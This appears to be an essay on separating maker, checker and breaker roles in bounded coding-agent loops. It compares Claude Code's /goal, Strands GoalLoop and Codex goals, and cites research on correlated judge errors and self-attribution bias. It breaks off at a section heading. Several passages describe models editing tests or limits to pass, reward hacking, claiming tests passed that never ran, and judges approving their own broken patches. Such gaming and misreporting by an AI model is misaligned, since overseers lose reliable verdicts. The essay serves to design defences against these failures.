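# Separating maker, checker and breaker roles in bounded autonomous agent loops

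## The three roles and the authority each holds

An agent loop is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, letting it act, observe the result and act again without a person prompting each step. Programmers use these loops mostly for coding, where the model can edit files and run commands, and a test can often determine whether an edit worked. In 2026 the practice became known as loop engineering, and vendors of coding agents added commands for it to their products.

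Every bounded agent loop has three roles, even if its designer didn't plan them. The maker produces a candidate, such as a code change or a report. The checker evaluates the candidate, and may be a test suite, a rule, a measurement, a second model or a person. The breaker decides whether the loop may make another attempt. It is named after the circuit breaker, not an attacker who tries to break the work. One component can hold all three roles, or several can share them, and this choice determines which mistakes go uncaught.

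### A bug, a test suite and a counter

Suppose an online shop computes the wrong total whenever a customer enters a discount code, and a programmer hands the bug to an agent loop.

The model reads the bug report and the source code, then edits the code to produce a patch. The harness, the ordinary program surrounding the model, then runs the shop's test suite. Each test is a small program that gives the code a known input and compares the output with the right answer. If the suite returns an exit code of zero, meaning that every test passed, the harness accepts the patch and the loop ends. If it returns any other number, the harness adds one to a counter. While the counter is below five, the model receives the list of failed tests and tries again. When the counter reaches five, the harness stops and reports the bug as unrepaired.

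In this loop, the model is the maker, the test suite is the checker and the counter is the breaker. One pass through making and judging is an attempt, and the loop allows five. It is a bounded loop, meaning that its attempts, time or spending have a limit the maker cannot raise.

| Role | May read | May write | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker (the model) | Bug report, source code, list of failed tests | The patch | How to attempt the repair |
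| Checker (the test suite) | The patched code and its behaviour | A verdict and a list of failures | Whether the patch passes |
| Breaker (the counter) | The verdict and the number of attempts so far | The count, and a signal to go on or stop | Whether another attempt may start |

Restrictions on what each component may write matter at least as much as its permissions. If the model can edit the tests as well as the source code, it can make a failing suite pass without fixing the bug. If it can edit the file that sets the limit of five, it can raise the limit. The breaker doesn't need to understand discount codes. It compares two numbers, and a programmer can read all of its code in a minute, which is an advantage over a breaker that is itself a language model.

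### Five ways to group the roles

Three roles can be divided among components in five ways. One component can hold all three, each role can have its own component, or one component can hold two roles while another holds the third, which can happen in three ways.

When one model holds all three roles, it writes a patch, reviews it, and decides whether the bug is fixed and it can stop. Nothing outside the model influences that decision. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026), a position paper on the design of agent loops, lists a similar design among its anti-patterns, a raw model inside an unbounded retry with no real check. Such a loop may stop after one attempt with a broken patch and a confident report, or it may run all night on a bug it cannot fix, and the designer has no control over which happens.

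If the model no longer controls the counter but still judges its own patches, the loop stops after at most five attempts and the bill stays small. However, it has no protection against self-approval, because the same component produces and passes the patch. In *Loop Engineering*, an essay on coding practice, Osmani (2026) observes that the model that wrote the code is "way too nice" when it grades the result. Macedo draws a stronger claim from earlier experiments, that when the generator and judge are the same model, the score rises while the real quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking. A counter doesn't prevent it, because the model can pass a wrong patch on the first attempt, before the limit applies.

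The opposite pairing keeps the test suite independent but lets the maker decide whether to continue, so the maker can extend its own run. A designer can easily build this arrangement by accident, by writing "try at most five times" into the model's instructions and enforcing the limit nowhere else. The maker may count its attempts correctly, but nothing stops it if it doesn't. Letting the maker grant itself more attempts is more dangerous than letting it give up early, which only hands the bug back to a person.

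The remaining pairing combines checker and breaker in one judge, separate from the maker, who examines the work and sends the maker back until it passes. *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (PHP Architect, 2026) gives "Make these tests pass" as the classic short loop. The agent runs the tests, reads the failures, edits the code and runs the tests again until they succeed. The maker can't approve its own work or extend the loop, but a single judgment now decides both whether the work is right and whether the loop continues. Suppose one test in the shop's suite needs a network connection and the machine has none. Every patch fails, including the right one. Failing a right candidate is a false rejection, and in this loop each false rejection also sends the maker back to work, with no limit on how often this can happen.

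When the checker and breaker are merged, another attempt starts whenever the verdict is "fail". A separate counter adds only the condition that fewer than five attempts have been made. The same faulty test then leads to five attempts and a report that the bug remains. PHP Architect's advice to set an iteration limit before starting amounts to adding this condition. The limit doesn't help with the opposite error, a false acceptance, because a wrong patch that passes the checker ends the loop under either rule without triggering the breaker.

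Separating all three roles rules out these faults by construction, but the loop can still go wrong because separate components are not necessarily independent. If the maker and checker are two calls to the same model with the same conversation, their opinions will be nearly identical in practice. Macedo recommends using distinct agents, sessions or models so that the two don't share context. Separation also raises costs. Osmani points out that every extra agent does its own model and tool work, and so uses more tokens, the units of text by which vendors charge. A limit of five patches will also sometimes stop a maker whose sixth would have been right.

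A loop can also lack one of the roles. In mid-2025 the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published what he called the Ralph Wiggum method, a short shell script that repeatedly feeds an agent the same goal. In its simplest form the script has no breaker, so stopping the loop is left to whoever is around to kill the process.

### What can serve as a checker

The test suite in the example is a strong checker of a particular kind, and plenty of work admits nothing so strong. Macedo arranges the possibilities on a five-level ladder, with the most rigorous at level 1:

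1. A deterministic check, such as an exit code, an assertion, or a comparison with a stored correct output. Run twice on the same patch, it gives the same answer.
2. A rule applied to the text: a linter (a program that flags suspect code), a required format, or a policy, for instance that no patch may touch the payment module.
3. Field truth, which is real but slow. The patch goes live, and after a week the wrong totals have stopped or they have not.
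4. A second model that scores the patch against a rubric. This yields an opinion.
5. A person who approves the patch. Macedo classes this as supervision and not as automated verification.

Macedo calls levels 1 and 2 the autonomous zone because those checks can run immediately with nobody present. The main warning about the ladder is not to treat level 4 like level 1 by reporting a model's opinion as confidently as a test result. If a loop must use a model as a judge, Macedo wants it to be a different model from the one that did the work.

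The shop's test suite is a little hard to classify, because Macedo places exit codes on level 1 but lists "tests" under level 3. Presumably the level 3 tests are those that need a slow or live environment. A suite that finishes in seconds on the same machine and returns an exit code behaves like a level 1 check. Macedo's worked example, a loop that raises test coverage, also relies on a command that exits with zero.

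Macedo read and classified all fifty entries in the Loop Library, a public catalogue of agent loops. Half rely mainly on a level 1 check and a fifth on level 2. Eleven rely on a model judge, and most of these add a separate checker or critic. Only one loop has a person as its main check, although 36 per cent include a human approval step, chiefly before destructive, financial or external actions. These figures are one researcher's reading of one catalogue, which probably makes the practice look better than it is because people publish the loops they are pleased with.

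Macedo's survey counts 78 per cent of the loops as "solo", meaning that a single agent runs them, and only 18 per cent as splitting maker from checker. Because these figures count agents, they understate how often the roles are separated. The bug-repair loop would count as solo, yet its model approves nothing, because a test suite checks its work and the harness reads the result. The checker can be a plain program, as long as the maker does not control the verdict.

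A check's level on the ladder is not enough to decide whether to trust it. A deterministic test that the maker can rewrite is less trustworthy than a mediocre model judge that the maker cannot influence. Even a test suite the maker has not changed covers only the cases someone thought to include. If no test combines a discount code with a refund, a patch that breaks refunds on discounted orders will pass at level 1 every time.

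Having a person at level 5 does not guarantee that someone will catch a loop's mistakes either. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) describes asking an agent to study competing products and draft changes to close the gaps. He read the research but did not look closely enough at the code, and almost published changes that would have made the product more complicated for little gain. He says he had delegated the task and nearly delegated the judgment too. Macedo cites a study in which users trusted plausible-looking plans too readily, and concludes that human approval belongs at the irreversible step, not at the routine ones.

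### Where the separation comes from

The idea is much older than language models. By 1975, computer security had a principle called separation of privilege: a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. When different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes and the commands that fire nuclear weapons both work this way.

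Two other principles from the same period also apply to agent loops. Least privilege means that every program should run with only the permissions its job requires, which is the reason for the "may write" column in the table above. Fail-safe defaults mean that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to grant it. Mistakes in such a system tend to cause refusals, which somebody soon notices, whereas mistakes in a system that permits by default can go unnoticed for a long time. An agent loop should therefore make another attempt only if the breaker explicitly allows it, and should stop if the counter's file is missing or unreadable.

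In April 1987 David Clark of M.I.T. and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had focused on the defence establishment's need for confidentiality at the expense of integrity, the protection of data against improper change. Commercial users, they said, needed integrity more. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, on a meeting held that October, lists the three foundations of their proposed policy: separation of duties, an audit trail, and well-formed transactions, which let users change data only through approved procedures.

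Separation of duties applies to each piece of work, so one person can hold different roles on different pieces. A clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques against others, but may not issue a cheque against a voucher they prepared. The same rule applies to agents, so a model may write one patch and review another, but may not review a patch it wrote.

The terms "maker" and "checker" come from banking. In the Dual Approval feature of its online platforms for commercial customers, Citi calls the person who creates a request the maker and the person who approves it the checker. Citi reasons that everyone eventually makes a mistake, and a second person may catch it. Two people can also miss the same mistake, as later happened with a payment at Citibank. Some places make the arrangement compulsory, including the UAE, where the central bank's *Article 6* (2018) requires banks to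 maintain appropriate segregation of duties and dual control.

A payment, though, is normally a single act. The maker enters it, the checker approves or rejects it, and no machine automatically resubmits a corrected version. Banks therefore had little need for a separate officer with authority to limit the number of tries. Automatic repetition creates that need, which software engineers encountered when programs kept calling a remote service that had stopped responding. Their solution was the software circuit breaker, which blocks further calls once failures reach a threshold. In *Circuit Breaker*, Fowler (2014) credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularizing the pattern.

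Loop engineering combined the two lines. PHP Architect recounts that by the spring of 2026 the vendors had turned Huntley's script into a supported feature, with OpenAI adding Goals to Codex and Anthropic adding a goal command to Claude Code in May. Osmani's essay followed in June, and its firmest structural advice was to keep the agent that writes separate from the agent that checks. *What is loop engineering?*, an IBM explainer by Belcic and Stryker (2026), also recommends a maker/checker structure and adds that some platforms assign a separate subagent (a helper that the main agent or the platform starts for one job) to decide when the loop should end.

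Maker-checker is an established term that has been used in banking for decades, but the three-part naming of maker, checker and breaker appears to have no settled source. Macedo covers the breaker's power under a stopping rule, which includes a budget ceiling and a detector for lack of progress. Belcic and Stryker describe a component that exercises this power but don't give it a separate name. "Breaker" is a convenient label for a power that existing designs already assign, often implicitly.

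### Four properties of a sound division

Whatever its components, a loop can be held to four properties.

The no-self-approval rule means that no component may approve a candidate it produced. It also prohibits indirect self-approval, such as a maker choosing which tests the checker runs.

Evidence for a verdict is trustworthy when the maker could neither invent nor alter it. An in-band checker sees only what the maker has written or produced within the session, so its only evidence may be the maker's claim that all tests passed. An out-of-band checker gathers its own evidence from outside the session, through a channel the maker cannot write to. Honest evidence can still be too narrow. Osmani gives the example of an agent that is confident about a page's speed because it measured the desktop version, when the programmer cared about phones. A checker that reads only the agent's measurements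 will agree with the agent.

A loop is guaranteed to end if somebody sets a limit before it starts and the loop stops at that limit whatever the maker and the checker do. Counting attempts is not quite enough, because the counter advances only when an attempt finishes. If a test hung during the second attempt, the shop's loop would wait forever with three attempts unused. The loop also needs a time limit on each attempt, and probably a spending limit if each attempt costs money.

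These three properties all serve safety, which for a loop means that it accepts no unsupported result and makes no forbidden attempt. Safety alone is easy to achieve. If the counter's limit is zero, the shop's loop never approves its own work, never relies on bad evidence and ends at once, but the discount code stays broken. The fourth property, liveness, therefore requires that the loop eventually accept good work and finish.

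Liveness conflicts with the other properties however the roles are grouped. A stricter checker accepts fewer wrong patches but also rejects more correct ones. Raising the limit from five attempts to fifty gives the maker more chances to find the repair, but it also gives an imperfect checker up to forty-five more chances to pass a wrong patch.

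## Claude Code's goal command: the judge also continues the loop

The shop's loop stopped after five attempts because its programmer had written a counter. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in loop with no such counter. Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026), a digest of new releases, introduced it as the `/goal` command in version 2.1.139. The user types the command followed by a condition of up to 4,000 characters, and the model immediately starts work, using the condition as its instructions.

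A turn is everything the model does before it hands control back, which may include dozens of edits and commands. After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second, smaller model, the evaluator. The evaluator is Haiku by default on Anthropic's API, according to Anthropic's manual page, *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. It returns a verdict of met, not yet met or impossible, with a short reason.

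Suppose the shop's programmer types `/goal all tests in test/discount pass`. The model finds that the code subtracts the discount twice and edits the file. It runs the tests, two of them fail, and it ends its turn. The evaluator reads the test output in the conversation and returns "not yet met", giving the two failures as its reason. Claude Code starts another turn with that reason as guidance. The model fixes the remaining fault and reruns the tests. The evaluator then returns "met", and the goal clears.

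### Every way a goal ends or pauses

Anthropic documents several other exits, and the power to use them lies in different places.

| Event | Effect on the goal | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict is "met" | Claude Code clears it and records it as achieved | Evaluator |
| The verdict is "impossible" | Claude Code clears it and records it as failed, with the reason | Evaluator |
| A turn fails on an error the user must fix: failed authentication, no credit, a conversation too long to compress, or an unavailable model | Claude Code clears it and prints a warning | Claude Code |
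| The user clears it, sets a new goal, starts a new conversation, or presses Ctrl+C in a non-interactive run | It ends | User |
| The model answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool | The loop stops, but the goal stays set until the user's next prompt | Claude Code |
| A rate limit, a usage limit or a user's own script ends the turn | It pauses | The service or the script |
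| A passing fault, such as an overloaded server, interrupts an interactive session | Claude Code retries three times, then pauses it | Claude Code |

If the user closes a session with an active goal and resumes it later, Claude Code restores the condition but resets the turn count, timer and token count. Claude Code also postpones the evaluation while a background command or subagent is running, so the judge does not reach a verdict before a long test run finishes.

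### Which powers the command separates

In an ordinary session, Claude stops when it judges its own work done. The goal command gives that decision to an evaluator, which Anthropic describes as "a fresh model rather than the one doing the work". This is a real improvement over self-approval. However, the evaluator's verdict also determines whether another turn starts, so the evaluator acts as the checker and fills most of the breaker role.

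The evaluator can also abandon the task by returning an "impossible" verdict, whereas a test suite can only pass or fail a patch. This helps if the condition depends on a file that doesn't exist, since no number of turns would satisfy it. But the evaluator could also return this verdict for a bug that one more turn would have fixed.

Claude Code can end a `/goal` loop even when the evaluator would continue it. It implements `/goal` as a Stop hook, a check that runs automatically whenever the model finishes responding. If Stop hooks send the model back eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides the next refusal and ends the turn. According to Anthropic, the count resets to zero each time the model calls a tool. The cap therefore stops a model that only exchanges messages with its evaluator, but not one that edits a file and runs a command every turn without making progress.

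Anthropic limits several of the secondary ways the loop can continue: eight continuations without a tool call, three automatic retries after a fault, and three prompts to check on background work while a session sits idle. The ordinary cycle, in which the model works and the evaluator judges the goal not yet met, has no built-in limit on turns or spending.

Users can write a limit into the condition, and Anthropic suggests a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". The working model reports its progress against the clause each turn, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the limit has been reached. The loop is still not strictly bounded, because the limit depends on the working model's reports and on the same evaluator whose mistakes it should contain. Claude Code counts evaluated turns and tokens itself, but it only displays the counts. If the condition is "all tests pass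 or stop after 20 turns", reaching turn 20 also arguably satisfies it, so the evaluator may return "met" while the bug is still there.

Claude Code provides two firm limits outside the goal, both for print mode, in which it runs a task from a single command without a conversation. `--max-turns` limits the number of turns and has no default. It counts "agentic turns", which may be smaller units than the turns the evaluator sees, so a programmer should try it on a short task before relying on a particular number. `--max-budget-usd` stops the run when its estimated cost reaches a given amount, but spending can overshoot, so Anthropic advises leaving headroom.

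### When the transcript reports tests that never ran

Suppose the model edits the discount code and ends its turn with the claim that all 42 tests pass, though it ran none of them. The evaluator is an in-band checker, so it sees this claim but cannot run a command or open a file to check it. A careful evaluator would notice that no test output comes before the claim and send the model back to work. The programmer can make this more likely by following Anthropic's advice to state in the condition what would prove success, for instance that `npm test` must exit with zero.

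Stale evidence is harder to catch. The model might run the suite, see every test pass, tidy one more line of code and finish. The conversation now contains genuine output from a passing run, but for a version of the code that no longer exists. If the tidying broke something, even an attentive reader of the transcript could accept the patch. (The signup-page experiment, discussed later, measures how judges fare when a transcript is all they have.)

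A turn limit can't catch either false acceptance, but a Stop hook that runs a script can. Whenever the model tries to finish, the script runs the test suite on the current files, so the check doesn't rely on the model's report of the results. If the script exits with code 0, the hook doesn't block the stop. If it exits with code 2, Claude Code blocks the stop and passes the script's error message to the model.

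Exit codes make this easy to get wrong. Many test programs exit with code 1 when a test fails, but Anthropic explains that most hooks treat any code other than 0 or 2 as a non-blocking error and let the action go ahead. A hook that merely runs such a test program would let the model stop with a broken patch, leaving only an error notice in the transcript. To prevent this, the script must exit with code 2 on every failure. Under the older security principles, the default should be to block the action, and a hook can be configured to do this when it fails.

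Claude Code also offers an agent hook, which starts a second model with its own tools. That model can take up to 50 turns to inspect the files before it returns a result. This would catch an invented test run too, but the result is still a model's judgment. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and recommends scripts for production work.

### When the evaluator never says yes

Now suppose the model repairs the discount correctly in its first turn, but the programmer has written a looser condition, that the total must be right for every kind of order. The evaluator flags that nothing in the conversation covers gift cards, so the model writes a gift-card test, which passes. The evaluator then flags gift cards combined with refunds. Each request sounds reasonable, but none concerns an actual defect.

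The eight-continuation cap never applies, because the model uses tools in every turn. The evaluator could declare the condition impossible, but it has no reason to while the work seems to be advancing. A turn clause might stop the loop. The same evaluator applies it, but counting to 20 is easier than judging a discount system, so the clause is worth writing. Without one, the run continues until the user, an account limit or an error stops it, and the model risks damaging a correct patch with every extra turn.

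Adding the test script alongside the goal probably won't fix this, because the evaluator still keeps the loop going after every turn, even when the script exits with zero. To fix it, the script has to replace the evaluator, so that a passing test suite is enough to let the model stop.

A script can also be wrong repeatedly, like the shop's test that needed a network connection. Anthropic's remedy is to have the script check `stop_hook_active`, a field that is true when a Stop hook has already sent the model back, and let the model finish if it is true. A script that does exactly this acts as a breaker with a very low limit, because the model gets one more try and can then stop even if the tests still fail.

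A programmer who wants to limit a run to five attempts needs a script that keeps its own count in a file the model cannot write to. According to Anthropic, Claude stops processing when a hook returns `"continue": false`. A hook that ends the turn also pauses a goal, so a counting script run as a hook should be able to halt a `/goal` run regardless of the evaluator's verdict. For an unattended run in print mode, `--max-turns` or `--max-budget-usd` does much the same without a script. The spending cap does not count money spent before a session was resumed, so a scheduler that automatically resumes a stopped session would give it a new budget each time.

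### Two other divisions of the same loop

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents in Python or TypeScript, has a plugin called *GoalLoop* whose limits the judge does not control. The programmer supplies a goal, a maximum number of attempts and a timeout. After each response, the plugin runs a validator. If the response fails and both attempts and time remain, the plugin sends the feedback to the agent and calls it again. Once either runs out, the plugin stops retrying, even if the last response failed.

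The validator can be a model that judges a goal written in plain language, or a function. One example in the documentation uses a function that runs the test program pytest and returns the end of its output as feedback, with a limit of ten attempts. For the shop, this arrangement handles both failures. Claims that the tests passed don't affect the function's result, and the limit ends a run of wrong rejections. The plugin also reports separately whether the work passed and why the loop stopped, so nobody should mistake an exhausted budget for a success.

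The plugin's defaults are weaker than its design. Both limits are infinite unless the programmer sets them, and the plugin only warns when neither is set. By default, the judge for a plain-language goal uses the same model as the agent, whereas Claude Code's judge uses a separate small model. The plugin checks the timeout only between attempts, so a run can exceed its time limit by the length of one attempt. If a test hung inside the validator, the plugin would presumably never reach its next timeout check.

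OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent, divides the roles in almost the opposite way. Codex added goals on 30 April 2026, about two weeks before Claude Code did. OpenAI's *Prompting* says that Codex uses the text of the goal to decide both what to do next and whether the task is complete. The maker therefore judges its own work. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* requires the model to first audit that work by comparing the objective with concrete evidence such as changed files, test results and benchmark output. The model can rerun the tests during the audit, which Claude Code's evaluator cannot do. But the auditor is still the model that wrote the patch, and OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says Codex stops when "it's confident it has reached the stopping condition."

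Codex separates the power to continue more than Claude Code does. It starts another turn only if the goal is active and within budget, the session is idle, and the user has no message waiting. One automatic turn without a tool call suppresses the next, while in Claude Code it takes eight. The model may mark a goal complete, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it, or declare its budget spent.

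Willison and Shi differ on how firmly the surrounding program enforces this. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, thought the feature worked mainly through two prompts that Codex adds at the end of a turn. If so, the budget would depend partly on the model following those prompts. Shi, in *Codex Source Dive (II)*, reads the source code as a set of states and checks that the program maintains outside the model, with prompts as only one part. OpenAI's account of who may change a goal's status fits Shi's reading better. Shi also stresses that a goal that has run out of budget counts as limited, not complete. A turn clause in Claude Code's condition can blur this distinction.

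| Loop | Judges the work | Permits another attempt | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code `/goal` | A smaller model that reads the conversation | The same verdict, apart from a few stops by Claude Code | None built in; a clause in the condition, or options in print mode |
| Strands GoalLoop | A judge model or a programmer's function | The plugin, after a failing verdict | Attempts and time, both infinite by default |
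| Codex goals | The working model, after an audit | The Codex program | A token budget, if the user configures one |

On the shop's bug, Codex could mistakenly conclude that the tests had passed, and no second model would check that conclusion. If it instead kept deciding to continue, a configured budget would stop it.

### Why the simple design is often enough

To use Claude Code's version, the programmer types one line and doesn't have to write a script, edit a settings file or handle exit codes. The evaluator runs on a cheap model, and Anthropic says its cost is typically negligible compared with that of the main work. The evaluator's reasons appear in the transcript, so the programmer can see why the loop is still going.

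The goal command works best when the condition is a plain fact that appears in the conversation as the work is done. Anthropic's example is "All tests in `test/auth` pass", which works because Claude runs those tests anyway and the evaluator can read the result. The evaluator is then mostly reading a result rather than critiquing the work. Osmani warns that it only looks for the rules the user specified, and he does not count it as the independent checker he recommends. His sample goal suits this limited role because it asks for a performance score of at least 92 in the output of Lighthouse, a tool that measures web pages. It also tells the loop to stop after ten turns and to abort after two without improvement.

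The missing limit also matters less when somebody is watching. A goal does not change Claude Code's permission settings, so in manual mode Claude Code still prompts before running any command the user has not already allowed, and the user can clear the goal at any time. Running the loop unattended means switching to auto mode, which approves those commands automatically, so nobody is there to notice pointless turns. A programmer who leaves the loop running overnight should start it in print mode with a spending cap.

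## Separate checkers that share the maker's mistake

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million, enough to repay a loan that was not due for another three years. Three people had reviewed the payment before it went out. Citibank sued the lenders who kept the money, and Judge Jesse Furman's opinion of February 2021, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, explains how all three reviewers missed the error.

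In Citibank's "six-eye" review, a maker entered the payment into the bank's loan software (Flexcube), a checker verified the entry, and an approver gave final permission. The maker and checker worked for a contractor in India, and the approver was a Citibank manager in Delaware. Nobody approved their own entry, as the no-self-approval rule requires.

The payment was part of a restructuring. Staff had to enter it in Flexcube as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal (the sum borrowed) to an internal "wash" account so that it stayed in the bank. This required entering the wash account's number in three fields, labelled PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, but the maker filled in only PRINCIPAL. The bank's manual listed all three fields, but the maker, checker and approver all believed that one was enough. Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but without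 an amount, and everyone expected the interest to leave anyway.

Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the roughly $500 million they had not returned. An appeals court vacated that decision in September 2022. Dickinson Law (2022), in *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly*, called Citibank's error a "fat finger" mistake.

Calling the Citibank error a slip of the finger is a little misleading, because a second person is quite good at catching those. Two people rarely mistype the same digit. At Citibank, all three reviewers had the same wrong idea of what a correct entry looked like, so the entry looked right to each of them, and the second and third reviews added almost no protection. A fourth reviewer with the same belief would presumably have approved it too.

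### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Suppose the shop replaces its test suite with a second model. The maker gets 20 per cent of its patches wrong, and the checker misses 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 patches, 200 are wrong and 20 of those get through, which is 2 per cent of the total. This assumes the checker is equally likely to miss every kind of error.

Now suppose half of the wrong patches come from a mistake that both models make, such as treating an item's full price as the correct refund even when the customer bought it at a discount. The checker passes all 100 of these patches. It also misses 10 per cent of the other 100, so 110 wrong patches get through, or 11 per cent of the total.

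In general, the share of wrong patches accepted on a single attempt is

e × (s + (1 − s) × m)

where e is the maker's error rate, s is the share of its errors that fall in the blind spot, and m is the checker's miss rate on the rest. Even a small blind spot matters. If it covers a tenth of the maker's errors, 3.8 per cent of patches are wrong and accepted, nearly twice the independent figure.

The formula also shows why Citibank's approver added so little. If a third reviewer independently misses 10 per cent of errors, false acceptances fall from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If the third reviewer has the same blind spot as the other two, false acceptances fall only from 11 per cent to 10.1 per cent.

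A programmer could easily overlook the problem when testing the checker, because the miss rate depends on whose mistakes the checker has to find. If the planted errors happen to lie outside the blind spot, the test would show a miss rate of 10 per cent, but the real rate on this maker's patches is 55 per cent.

### How often models make the same mistake

The halves and tenths above are invented, so we still need to measure how much real models' errors overlap. Raw agreement is a poor measure because accurate models often agree even when they are unrelated. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions.

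Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly and their answers are independent, both will be right on 64 per cent of questions and pick the same wrong option on about 1.3 per cent, so they will agree by chance on 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, CAPA is about 0.42. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that narrowly disagree count as more alike than two that disagree confidently.

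Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford, they compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Random choice among the wrong options would produce a match a third of the time, but the models matched 60 per cent of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 12.7 per cent by chance. The chance figures are probably a little low, because they rest on the assumption that all wrong options are equally tempting, and people who write exam questions try to include a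 plausible wrong answer.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often. But on HELM, a model's accuracy predicted agreement more strongly than its company did. A different company name is also weak evidence of a different underlying model. Kim and colleagues also found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both missed, though neither company had announced any connection between them.

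Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response from pairs where the right choice was known. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

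### What a panel of judges adds

Designers who doubt a single model judge sometimes add more judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, together they provide roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on items that 100 people had already labelled. With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time.

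Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli counted a model as wrong whenever it disagreed with the majority of human annotators, and people disagree about such sentences too. A bug in a discount calculation is less open to interpretation. Even so, Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the whole panel on all three language datasets.

A panel whose errors are more independent can still be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller open-weight ones, which shared few errors with the leading models but made many more overall. This raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.88 independent votes to 3.83, and its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time. The three leading models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes, but their majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time.

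### Why a judge favours a similar maker

A model that judges an answer without an answer key has to compare it with the answer it would give itself. If the maker and the judge make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on HELM, where each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, often by more when those models came from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, since a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer differs. In a loop, a weak checker would therefore also reject correct work from a strong maker.

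Goel and colleagues tested the link to similarity more directly. They had 39 models answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style benchmark, in free text, and nine judges marked the answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which was used to measure their true accuracy and their similarity to each judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 per cent to 41.

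Across the nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, because better models also resemble good judges more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained significant for every judge. They acknowledge that this does not show that similarity causes higher scores. Showing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody has a clean way to do that.

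### When the checker reviews its own work

If similar models favour one another, a model should be most biased when judging its own work. Early studies seemed to confirm this. Panickssery and others showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and linked this ability to a preference for it. Wataoka and others argued the same year that models simply give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, as their own text is.

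Some of these findings have not held up well. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early experiments confused self-preference with quality, since a strong model may prefer its own answers to a weak model's because they are better. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75 per cent of the time with authorship hidden. But Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also chose Claude's code, 63 and 64 per cent of the time. Much of the remaining gap came from a preference for documented code, and after the researchers normalised the code, no significant self-preference remained. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), swapping the names on cybersecurity plans so that judges saw their own name on another model's work did not change the average score.

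Who the work is attributed to has little effect on a checker's judgment, then, but where the work appears in the conversation can have a large effect. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches for real software bugs and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. In one version, the model rated the patch in the conversation where it had written it. In the other, a user presented the same patch in a new conversation.

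Each score is the chance that a working patch receives a higher rating than a failing one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated its patch in the next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single turn. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, which can lead a checker to approve broken code. In another test, on code with a planted security hole, models in one setting were five times as likely to approve the patch when they treated it as their own earlier work.

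Telling the model "you wrote this" in a new conversation made little difference, and neither did letting it reason more. The effect also mostly disappeared when the patch in the conversation came from another model. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of other models' patches would see a score of 0.99, but the deployed agent would score about 0.9 on its own work.

Codex's audit of its own patches is a similar case, although Codex can rerun the tests, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked only for a rating. Their study also used short exchanges, and nobody has shown how large the bias is after hours of work.

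### Four kinds of independence

When designers call a checker "separate", they may mean any of four things.

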